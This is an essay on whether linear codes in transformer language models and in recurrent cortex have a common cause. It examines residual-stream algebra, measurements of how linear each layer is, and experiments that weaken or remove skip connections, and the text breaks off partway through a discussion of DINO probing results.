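# Residual Streams and Recurrent Cortex: Do Transformers and Brains Have Linear Codes for Different Reasons?

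## What linear structure means and why its cause matters

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (usually a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. It consists of layers of numerical units, and the activity of all the units in a layer at one moment forms a list of numbers called the activation vector. Neuroscientists also work with activation vectors, such as the firing rates of a few hundred recorded neurons at one moment. A weighted sum of a language model's activity can recover the sentiment of a passage, and a weighted sum of activity in cortex, the brain's outer sheet, can often recover what an animal sees or is about to do. AI researchers call the general idea that information can be recovered this way the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) state it in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* as the claim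 that the intermediate layers of language models store features linearly, where a feature is any property of the text.

Something general about learning or computation may explain why both cortex and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) have codes that weighted sums can read. If so, findings from cortex count as evidence about models. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a self-described speculative post by the AI researcher who writes as Beren, makes this inference in passing. It lists the tolerable success of linear methods in neuroscience among fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence. But brains and transformers have different machinery, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

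Who is right depends on what causes the linear structure. If one component of the transformer produces it, a model without that component may lack it, whether or not cortex has it. If a pressure common to many learning systems produces it, new architectures should have it too, and recordings from cortex are some evidence about models nobody has examined yet. The internal "lie detectors" and fine control over models that Beren hoped for both depend on this structure.

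### A layer with two units

Garg and colleagues illustrate linear codes with the features *cat* and *happy*. We can add numbers to their example by using a layer with two units, where each degree of *cat* in the text adds the vector (1, 0) to the layer's activity and each degree of *happy* adds (1, 1). A text with *cat* at strength 3 and *happy* at strength 2 then produces the activation vector 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2). Weighting the first unit by 1 and the second by −1 recovers the strength of *cat*, since 5 − 2 = 3. Weights of 0 and 1 recover the strength of *happy*, which is 2.

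A weighted sum of this kind is a linear readout. When its weights are fitted on labelled examples, AI researchers call it a linear probe and neuroscientists call it a linear decoder. The vectors in the example point in directions in activation space, which has one axis per unit. Several directions together span a subspace, such as a plane through the origin. The best direction for reading a variable can differ from the direction that carries it. *Cat* enters the activity along (1, 0), but its readout weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the activity would raise the *cat* reading from 3 to 5 but also lower *happy* from 2 to 1.

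A variable has a fixed direction when a single direction carries it at every layer, moment or context under discussion. Suppose instead that *cat* adds (1, 0) at one moment and (0, 1) at the next, with *happy* absent. A decoder refitted at each moment recovers *cat* both times, but one that keeps the weights (1, 0) from the first moment returns zero at the second. In a moving code like this, the variable is linearly readable at each moment, but the readout changes over time.

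In a nonlinear code, no linear readout recovers the variable even at one moment. For example, a variable might be "on" when exactly one of two units is active, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and "off" when neither or both are, (0, 0) or (1, 1). The two "on" vectors add up to (1, 1), and so do the two "off" vectors. Any weighted sum of the units therefore has the same average for both groups, so no cut-off can separate them.

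Whether a code appears linear can depend on which variable one tries to read. Early work on a network that had learned the board game Othello suggested a nonlinear code for the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then probed for "my colour" against "opponent's colour" and found a linear code that could be edited by simple vector arithmetic. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if neither is the case. Because this is the both-or-neither pattern again, a linear probe for black against white can fail even when the network has a linear code for whose disc it is.

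### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention gathers information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, with a nonlinear step inside. Skip connections add each part's input to its output, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) writes both parts in this form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with classical feed-forward networks, in which each layer replaces the representation it receives. The vector at each token position in a transformer is therefore a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added, which researchers call the residual stream.

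A recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form *h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)), where *h*(*t*) is the state at step *t* and *x*(*t*) is the current input. The same function *f* acts at every step. It may preserve the old state and add to it, or it may overwrite, shrink or rotate it. The state's path through activation space over time is called its trajectory. Neuroscientists often model cortex as a recurrent network because its neurons have dense connections back to one another.

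The residual stream builds up across layers at one token position, whereas a recurrent state develops over time. People can easily overlook this difference when they compare transformers and brains as if each had a single code.

### Four claims under one name

Veitch, in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, counts at least three things that researchers have meant by the phrase. One is parallel differences between word vectors, as when *king* minus *queen* runs parallel to *man* minus *woman*. Another is the success of linear probes, and another the existence of vectors that change a single attribute of the output when someone adds them. A priori, he remarks, these have no obvious connection. For a comparison with brains a slightly different division is more useful:

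- Readability: a weighted sum recovers the variable at one layer and one moment.
- Fixed direction: the same direction works across layers, moments or contexts.
- Additivity: contributions combine by addition.
- Steerability: adding a vector to the activations changes behaviour as intended. Researchers call the procedure steering.

Language-model researchers often take linearity to mean a fixed direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes this hypothesis as the expectation that one direction corresponds, at least approximately, to a property, so that the activity's projection onto it rises or falls steadily with the property's presence. But a direction that is consistent in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image networks on changes such as the step from two to three, shown as handwritten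 digits, raised fingers, dots or spheres. They paired similar images of a two and a three, subtracted one activation vector from the other, and measured how well the differences lined up. The differences aligned better than chance in every case within one kind of image, but in only 46.9% of cases across kinds, ranging from 18.3% for dry to wet to 81.7% for ancient to modern. Networks with more consistent directions within a kind also tended to share directions across kinds. Language models may well be less fragmented than these vision networks, since text names the shared concept outright.

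Features can also add exactly without being linearly readable. Garg and colleagues suppose that a layer's activity is exactly a sum of feature vectors, with *m* possible features of which at most *k* are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) units are enough to recover the features. If the decoding must be linear, the number of units needed grows almost with the square of *k*. A layer whose size falls between these two could hold features that some algorithm could recover, even though no set of weighted sums would recover them all to the required accuracy.

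"Contributions" is also ambiguous. The outputs of a transformer's layers add because its designers built it that way, but whether the vectors for *cat* and *happy* add depends on what the network has learned, and experiments have to settle it. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), takes the learned kind of addition as the core of linearity. On his account, features compose by addition and grow in intensity by scaling, and a feature may occupy several dimensions. He mentions readability only as a possible further criterion, and is not confident that it belongs in the definition.

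Steering experiments show most clearly that decoding a signal from a network's activity does not guarantee that editing it will control the network's behavior. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, ranks the senses in which a network might "represent" something from weak, where a probe can extract a correlated signal, to strong, where editing that signal steers the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that medical language models' failures could be decoded from their activity, but fixed steering vectors did not correct them. It also cites a benchmark on Google's Gemma 2 in which simple probes were best at detecting concepts, but plain prompting steered the model better than every method that edited its representations.

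*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite gap. It studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activity. Some of them steered with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix to translate intermediate activity into words, produced nothing coherent from them. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the logit lens isn't fitted to the task and a probe that was might have done better.

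The claims are still related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality and found that steering was more reliable when examples and counterexamples of a behaviour were better separated along the steering direction. Veitch derives conditions under which parallel differences, probes and steering vectors all coincide. These conditions involve the function that turns a model's output scores into probabilities and a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. They don't hold automatically, so a cause that produces one of the four properties need not produce the others.

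Researchers also disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis covers. Csordás and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing a weak form, that networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong form, that they encode all concepts linearly. The weak form has ample support. Csordás and colleagues challenge the strong form with small recurrent networks that store a sequence of tokens by giving each position its own order of magnitude instead of its own direction. The comparison with brains concerns the weak form, since linear codes for some variables in cortex could hardly show that language models use only linear codes.

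### The separate-causes argument

The objection to learning about language models from brains can now take a definite shape:

1. Language models have linear codes because transformers have a residual stream.
2. Cortex has no such stream and computes by recurrence.
3. Information in cortex may therefore lie in trajectories, in the way activity changes, and not in any fixed direction.
4. So linear codes in cortex are not evidence about language models.

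No one is known to defend the whole chain, so it is best treated as an argument rather than anyone's position, though parts of it do circulate. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt reports that he commonly hears about the linearity of the residual stream, and that people use it to justify interpretability tools such as steering vectors. He rejects this justification because updates to the stream are additive, which he considers a much less powerful property than linearity. He discusses only the architecture and explicitly sets aside the linear representation hypothesis.

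The closest thing to a published defence of premise 1 is *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026). It lists the additive stream among its assumptions but attributes linear structure to the transformer's linear interfaces. These are the matrices through which attention passes information between positions, and the matrix that converts the final vector into scores for the next token. Saurez, Lee and Har argue that if one fixed matrix must read a feature in every context, the feature has to lie in a subspace that the matrix determines. Their theorem covers only features that a linear interface can already decode.

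Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced the usual linear output with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activity reached only about 20%. In some training runs, a linearly readable code appeared anyway. They left the skip connections unchanged, so a residual stream was evidently not enough to make the answer linearly readable. One small arithmetic task can't settle the question for language models, but the result counts against premise 1 as worded. "How the residual stream adds, and what adding guarantees" covers the algebra behind the premise, and "Networks with weakened or missing skip connections" covers the most direct experiments.

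Premise 2 draws a sharper distinction than some researchers would. The blog post *Serendipitous connections* interprets the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition, as a residual stream. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) does the reverse, treating the transformer's residual stream as a dynamical system that evolves across layers, much as neuroscientists treat cortex. Both reinterpret the systems more than they show that the two mechanisms match. "How recurrent cortical circuits produce linear codes" covers the evidence on what recurrence itself produces in cortex, and "Recurrent networks without a residual stream" covers the evidence for artificial systems.

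Premise 3 is easy to read too much into, because information that lies in a trajectory can still be linearly readable at every moment, as it is in a code whose directions change over time. It would stop being linearly readable only if the code were nonlinear. "Neural codes that change direction over time" covers the relevant recordings. The premise also depends on a contrast with language models, whose directions would have to stay fixed. "Recurrent states and shifting directions in language models" examines whether they do.

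Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that no cause of linear codes acts on both systems. Two completely different mechanisms can produce linear codes for the same reason, for instance because whatever reads the code next must be able to use it quickly. "Causes that brains and language models could share" examines the candidates, and "Whether brain evidence bears on language models" discusses how much an observation in cortex should change what we expect of a language model.

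## How the residual stream adds, and what adding guarantees

The separate-causes argument begins with the claim that language models have linear codes because transformers have a residual stream. Judging this claim requires knowing exactly what the stream's additions do. Let *h*(*l*) be the vector at one token position when it reaches block *l*. If *F*ₗ computes what the block adds, including what attention brings in from earlier positions, then

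*h*(*l* + 1) = *h*(*l*) + *F*ₗ(*h*(*l*))

In the common "pre-norm" design, attention and the feed-forward network each begin by normalising their input, which roughly means rescaling the vector to a standard length. This step is part of *F*, so the skip path carries the original vector forward unchanged. Applying the formula three times gives

*h*(3) = *h*(0) + *F*₀(*h*(0)) + *F*₁(*h*(1)) + *F*₂(*h*(2))

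where *h*(0) is the token's embedding. Every term in the sum has a weight of exactly 1.

### Reading from and writing to a shared channel

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Most interpretability researchers now use this picture. A layer "reads" by applying a matrix to the stream and "writes" by adding the output of another matrix to it.

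Because only addition happens between a write and a later read, multiplying the write and read matrices gives "virtual weights" between distant layers. Suppose a neuron in an early layer writes along (1, 0) and a neuron ten layers later reads with weights (1, −1). The virtual weight between them is 1. If the early neuron wrote along (1, 1) instead, the virtual weight would be 0 and the later neuron would not respond to it. A stream with thousands of dimensions has room for many such pairings in separate subspaces. The 2024 paper *Talking Heads* traced one case in which layers of GPT-2 communicate through a three-dimensional subspace.

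This picture has two consequences for linear codes. First, as Elhage and colleagues put it, information stays in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. Second, skip connections give all the layers a common coordinate system, which a network without them need not have. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire stream without changing the model's behaviour, as long as one also rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The rotation has to be the same at every layer, because the skip path carries vectors into later layers unchanged. In a network without skips, one could rotate the space between two layers alone and compensate in the matrices on either side.

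Elhage and colleagues also wrote that the stream has a "deeply linear structure", a phrase now better known than the models they studied. They worked mainly with toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and they set normalisation aside.

### Hewitt's objection

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the stream is linear with respect to. He grants that it is linear in the layers' outputs, since it is their sum. But each output depends nonlinearly on the stream, so a change to the stream at one layer changes every later layer's output.

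Suppose a stream consists of a single number, *h*, and a layer adds max(0, *h* − 2) to it. If *h* is 1, the layer adds nothing and the result is 1. Steering by +1 raises *h* to 2, the layer still adds nothing, and the result rises by 1. Steering by +3 raises *h* to 4, the layer now adds 2, and the result rises by 5. The final state is a sum in all three cases, but knowing this doesn't help predict the effect of steering.

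Hewitt attributes the problem mostly to the nonlinear step in the feed-forward network and to normalisation, and less to attention to other token positions. Normalisation can change the reading of one feature when another is added. Suppose that a feature contributes (3, 0) to the stream and that a layer divides its input vector by the vector's length before reading the first unit. On its own, the feature gives a reading of 1. If another feature adds (0, 4), the length rises to 5 and the reading falls to 0.6, although the first feature's contribution is still (3, 0).

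He also argues that the sum has nothing to do with skip connections. In a network without them, the activity at any layer is still a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest output and 0 on the rest. If such a sum were enough to make a network deeply linear, every network would be deeply linear. This is a good reply to anyone who infers linearity from the sum alone, but it leaves out that skip connections keep earlier outputs in the stream by giving them a weight of 1, whereas a network without skip connections discards them.

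One detail of the objection depends on the design. Hewitt denies that layers even write linearly, because he gives the feed-forward network as Norm(*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x*)), with the normalisation applied to its output. The usual pre-norm block, which Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, write out in full, normalises the input instead:

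*W*₂ σ(*W*₁ Norm(*x*))

Here nothing nonlinear comes after *W*₂, so the write is linear in the hidden neurons. It is a sum of the columns of *W*₂, each weighted by the activity of its hidden neuron. If a neuron's column is (1, 1) and its activity rises from 2 to 3, the write changes by (1, 1). Hewitt's main point still holds, because the hidden neurons are nonlinear functions of the stream.

Hewitt's objection is about what the architecture guarantees, and trained models can behave better than that. He says that adding a vector *v* doesn't, in general, change later layers by *f*(*v*) for some simple function *f*. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) found something close to a simple *f* for one family of vectors, those that make a model perform a particular task. A fitted matrix almost fully captured how injecting such a vector at a given layer changed the final layer's activity.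 Attention heads in the intervening layers rotated vectors injected early on towards task-related directions, so the matrix did more than pass the vectors along. Hewitt leaves room for such results, since he thinks skip connections probably make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information. He also accepts that the final layer's activity determines the model's output scores linearly, which matters in "Causes that brains and language models could share".

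### Any change can take the form of an addition

Additivity may seem to restrict what a layer can do to the stream, but by itself it forbids nothing. For any function *G*,

*G*(*x*) = *x* + (*G*(*x*) − *x*)

To turn *x* into *G*(*x*), a block only has to compute the difference *G*(*x*) − *x*, because the skip connection adds *x*. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives explicit weights for this. It adds two hidden neurons per dimension to the feed-forward network, one active when the input is positive and the other when it is negative. Together they output −*x*, which cancels the copy on the skip path and leaves only what the network would have produced without a skip connection.

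*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves a related result for whole transformers. A transformer with ordinary skips can compute exactly the same function as one whose skip path multiplies the stream by an arbitrary matrix, which might rotate the stream or wipe it out. The transformer with ordinary skips needs at most twice the width and four times the depth.

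Both constructions leave out normalisation, which slightly restricts what a pre-norm block can do. Doubling the length of the incoming vector changes neither the normalised input nor the block's update, so a single block can't cancel inputs of every length. This limit comes from normalisation, not addition, and matters little if the stream's length is predictable.

A two-unit example shows what is at stake for linear codes. Suppose that an early layer writes a feature as (1, 0).

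- A later block adds (0, 2). The stream is now (1, 2), and the weights (1, 0) still return 1.
- A layer without a skip turns the vector by 90 degrees, to (0, 1). The feature is still linearly readable, but only by the weights (0, 1).
- A residual block adds (−1, 1). The stream again becomes (0, 1), exactly as if the layer had no skip.

To imitate the rotation for a feature of strength 3, the residual block must add (−3, 3). For any vector (*a*, *b*), it must add (−*a* − *b*, *a* − *b*), which a single matrix can compute. Both kinds of layer change the feature's direction, and the feature is equally readable after either.

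Residual blocks can also create linear codes or destroy them. In the earlier example, no weighted sum of two units could recover the variable that is "on" when exactly one of them is active. If the stream has a third unit that starts at zero, a block can add max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to it, where *a* and *b* are the first two activities. The third unit is then 1 when the variable is on and 0 when it is off, so the weights (0, 0, 1) read it perfectly. The nonlinear step inside the block makes the variable linearly readable, and the addition only puts the result in the stream. A later block could subtract the same quantity, leaving the variable with only a nonlinear code again.

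Additivity makes it easier for layers to preserve features. A residual block with all its weights at zero leaves the stream unchanged. A layer without a skip connection erases everything when its weights are zero, and has to learn weights that copy a feature in order to preserve it. Additivity therefore also favours a basis that the layers share, which could help explain why a feature has the same direction at many layers. It does not by itself explain why the feature has a direction within any one layer.

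### Trained layers partly undo each other

If information persists in the residual stream only because that is the easiest option, training may override this default. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in 2021 in neurons and attention heads that seemed to clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that such reversals are routine. They ran seven families of open models on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and compared the updates from every pair of layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), updates from neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. For two updates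 of equal length, −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

The architecture does not force this pattern. It was absent from untrained models and from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer corrected it more strongly. The next layer cancelled the contribution one for one in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller set of others. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as each layer adding candidate features and the next layer removing the unsuitable ones. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, and the researchers suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, may be the reason.

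These measurements compare whole updates, not individual concepts, so we can't use them to determine how many concept directions persist through the whole model. They do show that a vector found in one layer's output may be largely gone a layer later, even though the skip connection carried it forward intact.

### How linear are the steps between layers?

A different line of work asks whether a single matrix can predict one layer's activity from the layer before. The best-known measurement dates from 2024. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected token vectors from two successive layers, centred both sets and scaled each to a total size of 1. They then found the matrix that best maps the first set onto the second. Their linearity score is 1 minus the squared error that remains:

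score = 1 − min over *A* of ‖*XA* − *Y*‖²

The scores were close to 1 for all the transformer decoders they tested, and they report a typical value of 0.99.

This score is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because the skip connection carries the block's input directly into its output. Suppose that a block's update is completely unpredictable from its input but only a tenth as long as the vector already in the stream. A matrix that simply copies the input then misses about 1% of the squared length, for a score of about 0.99. A thoroughly nonlinear block could therefore get a nearly perfect score. Razzhigaev and colleagues recognized this problem. They found that block outputs are small compared with the stream, and that linearity fell clearly once they subtracted the skip term.

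Their training experiments also separate how linear a layer's computation is from how well its result can be read linearly. They trained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of successive layers into alignment. The maps computed by the blocks became less linear, yet linear probes on the larger model's activity did better at a story-completion task. One task is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the algebra, in which these are different properties.

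Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, applied the same kind of fit token by token to newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. This follow-up is by largely the same team, so it isn't an independent replication, and the fit still includes the skip term. Two 2026 preprints come closer to an independent check because they fit only what the block adds. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted the update of each whole block, while Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted only the feed-forward part. In both, a score of 1 means that a matrix predicts the update perfectly.

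| Source | What the matrix predicts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | the next layer's whole vector, skip included | about 0.99 |
| Salfati | the block's update | GPT-2: about 0.95 throughout; Mistral 7B: 0.17 in the first block, 0.93 in the last |
| Whipp | the feed-forward network's update | GPT-2: 0.22 to 0.996; Pythia-160m: 0.45 to 0.99; llama-160m: 0.37 to 0.98 |

The two results for GPT-2 look hard to reconcile. Part of the gap may come from the different targets. Salfati also seems to have scored the maps on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit them, which makes the fit look better than it is, while Whipp used held-out tokens.

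Another reason is that both scores give more weight to directions in which activity varies a lot. Salfati found that after GPT-2's fourth block, just 2 of the stream's 768 dimensions account for 90% of its variance. A matrix can score well by predicting a few large dimensions and little else, even though the rest matter a great deal. When Salfati kept only the 8 dimensions with the most variance, which account for about 95% of the total variance, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 47 to 3,441.

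Whipp's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m bears most directly on the residual stream. The two models have the same width, number of blocks and activation function, and both have skip connections around every block. Replacing the feed-forward network in the second block with its best linear approximation raised perplexity by only 1.1 in GPT-2 but by 63 in Pythia. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a block is. The models are small and the study has a single author, but skip connections can't explain the difference because both models have them.

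Near-linearity is also fragile where it exists. Salfati replaced Mistral's final block with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because errors accumulated in the stream and each replacement changed the inputs to the next.

More flexible fits do better, but they no longer test for a single linear map. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted a separate simple map around each token, using tokens with similar activity, in several transformers and in Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The fitted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. Substituting the fit for the real layer changed the model's predictions more where the fit was worse, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.91 across models. Some of this is expected,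 since larger errors disturb the model more. Yoo takes it as a sign that the simple maps miss much of the important computation in the update.

### What training adds to the architecture

Aubry and colleagues traced the path of a token's vector through the layers of more than 30 language models. An untrained transformer already has its skip connections, so comparing models before and after training shows what the skips produce on their own.

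The straightness score rescales every step to length 1, then divides the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A perfectly straight path scores 1. Training straightened the path, lowering the average score from 6.54 to 4.25, but left it far from a straight line. In a model with 32 layers, a score of 4.25 would put the end point 7.5 steps from the start, compared with 32 for a straight line and 5.7 if every step were at right angles to all the others.

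Training also changed the spacing of the steps. Untrained models took roughly even steps, whereas in most trained models the stream's length grew by a similar factor at each layer. This growth weakens persistence in practice. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, a vector written at the start of a 32-layer model and left unchanged would be only about a fifth of its original size after the final normalisation. Later layers would have to read it with larger weights or write it again.

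Aubry and colleagues also examined which small changes to a block's input have the largest effect on its update, and in which directions those effects point. These directions lined up from one block to another in trained models, most strongly between neighbours, but not in untrained models. Skip connections give the blocks a common coordinate system from the start, but the blocks come to work along the same directions only through training. All of these models have skip connections, so testing whether training would align the blocks without them requires experiments that weaken or remove the skips.

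## Networks with weakened or missing skip connections

If skip connections cause linear codes, networks without them should have fewer linear codes or none. Researchers have built many networks without skips, mostly for images. Linear readouts of object classes work about as well in these networks as in networks with skips, and sometimes better. The experiments largely leave open whether a concept keeps the same direction from layer to layer without skips.

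### Linear codes before the residual stream

Word vectors had regular linear structure before transformers existed. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted the vector for *man* from the vector for *king*, added the vector for *woman*, and got a vector very close to *queen*. Word2vec, from the same year, learns such vectors by predicting which words occur near one another, and it has no stack of layers and so no skip connections. The arithmetic tests whether the difference between male and female has a fixed direction across word pairs, and whether it combines with the rest of a word's meaning by addition. Linzen (2016) pointed out that the usual scoring rule makes the result look better than it is, because it excludes the three input words from the possible answers even though one of them is often the nearest word.

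We can't tell from word vectors what happens in deep networks. A transformer's residual stream starts with similar vectors, so skip connections may preserve linear structure that a deep network without them would lose.

AlexNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks from 2012 and 2014, are deep and have no skip connections. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions that activated each unit with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "dog". In both networks, many single units matched a concept. This is the simplest form of readability, because the weighted sum puts all its weight on one unit. ResNet, which has skip connections, had more concept units than either network, but it also has many more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skips.

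In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) looked for concepts spread over many units. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activity on striped textures from its activity on random images, which gave them a direction for "striped". They then measured how the network's score for "zebra" changed when the activity moved slightly along that direction. The method tests readability and, for very small changes, steerability. It worked in GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which concatenate the outputs of parallel branches and have no additive skips.

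### Shrinking the skip with depth

These older networks differ from modern ones in many ways. A cleaner test changes the skip connections and leaves the rest alone. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, a paper from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, multiplied the vector on each skip path by a factor that shrinks with depth:

*h*(*l* + 1) = α(*l*) *h*(*l*) + *F*ₗ(*h*(*l*)), where α(*l*) = 1 − (1 − α_min) *l*/*L*

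Here *L* is the number of layers and α_min is the factor at the last layer. With 12 layers and α_min = 0.6, the factor falls from about 0.97 to 0.6. Each layer has two skips and the factors multiply, so the original input reaches the end with a weight of about 0.002, compared with 1 in a standard transformer.

The decay shortens the vector on the skip path but does not change its direction. A factor of 0.5 turns (4, 0) into (2, 0), which the same readout weights can still detect. The experiment therefore makes early contributions fade but leaves the layers' common coordinate system in place.

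Zhang and colleagues tried this in a masked autoencoder, a network that sees an image with most of it hidden and learns to fill in the missing pixels. An encoder turns the visible parts into activation vectors, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. This training uses no class labels. Afterwards they tested how well the encoder's activity could identify ImageNet's 1,000 object classes:

| Test | Standard skips | Decayed skips |
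| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 83.6% | 82.9% |

Of these tests, only the linear probe measures any of the four claims, and the claim it measures is readability. The nearest-neighbour test classifies an image by the 20 training images with the most similar activation vectors, so its result also depends on everything else that affects the activations. Suppose that class changes one unit's activation by 1 while lighting changes another's by 100. A linear probe can ignore the second unit, but the nearest neighbours will mostly be images with similar lighting. This may be why the second gain is so much larger than the first. Fine-tuning retrains every layer, so the score afterwards is weak evidence about the code the network started with.

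Zhang and colleagues also added connections that send the output of every other encoder layer directly to the decoder. In an ablation on 100 ImageNet classes, linear-probe accuracy was 61.5% with decay alone and 83.6% with decay plus the extra connections, compared with 76.5% with standard skips. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the 76.5% network had the extra connections, so the 7.1-point gain over it may not be due only to decay.

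The experiments with diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, are easier to interpret. U-ViT, the model used, has connections from encoder to decoder in both versions. Probe accuracy still rose with decay, from 72.8% to 76.1% on the 100 ImageNet classes and from 62.5% to 66.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. So decay seems to help as long as fine detail has another way to reach the decoder.

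Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to 61.5% to the decoder's need for fine detail when it reconstructs pixels. If that detail can reach the decoder only through the last encoder layer, that layer has to hold it, which leaves less room for more abstract information such as object class. On this account, skip connections can raise or lower readability by changing what a layer has to carry.

They also suspect that decay helps by concentrating activity in fewer directions. Early in training, stronger decay did go with fewer directions and better probe accuracy, but the relationship became less clear later. Decay also helps much less when training uses class labels. The preprint version, *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024), reports that decay raised accuracy only from 93.6% to 94.4% in a ResNet trained to classify a small subset of ImageNet.

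### Removing skips from transformers

Removing skips altogether is harder than weakening them. In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) note that earlier deep networks could do well without skips, and argue that attention depends on them in a way other components do not. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), a standard transformer without skips failed to train, with its loss stuck at around 7.5. A modified form of attention fixed this but trained much more slowly.

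The difficulty arises because training adjusts the early layers by tracing how a small change there would affect the output, and that change passes through every later layer. Each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the ratio of its largest scaling factor to its smallest is its condition number. If a layer scales one direction by 1 and another by 0.01, its condition number is 100, and the combined condition number of six such layers can reach a trillion. Training can then adjust almost nothing that lies along the shrunken direction. In this simple case, a skip connection adds 1 to both factors, making them 2 and 1.01, and the combined condition number of six layers is only about 60.

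In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to attention's starting weights. Before training, each token attends almost equally to every token, so all tokens receive nearly the same average. If two tokens have the values 3 and 1, equal attention gives both 2, and the difference disappears. A skip connection restores the difference by adding the original values back, which gives 5 and 3.

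They repaired this without changing the architecture, by choosing better starting weights:

- The matrices that decide where attention goes make each token attend mostly to itself. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the values 3 and 1 become 2.8 and 1.2, so most of the difference survives.
- The matrices that decide what attention passes on stretch every direction equally.

Their analysis assumes that the worst-conditioned block limits the whole network, and they did not check the conditions under which this holds. The repair worked in practice, though. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to classify ImageNet images with AdamW, the usual training algorithm, and with SOAP, which also takes the curvature of the loss into account:

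| 12-layer vision transformer | AdamW | SOAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With skips | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without skips, usual starting weights | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without skips, new starting weights | 78.1% | 80.8% |

A vision transformer classifies images with a linear readout of its last layer, so these accuracies measure readability. Removing the skips lowered accuracy by almost 19 points under AdamW, but better starting weights recovered most of that drop. With those weights and the SOAP optimizer, the network without skips slightly outperformed both networks that had them. So if removing the skips lowers readability, the reason may only be that the network trained badly.

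Training for classification with a linear readout forces the classes to become linearly readable, so it is a weak test of where linear codes come from. Ji and colleagues also trained smaller models with DINO, which uses no labels. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, and its standard design puts a small nonlinear network between the network's activity and the training objective. They then used a linear probe to label the object or material at each location in an image, and scored how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, out of 100.

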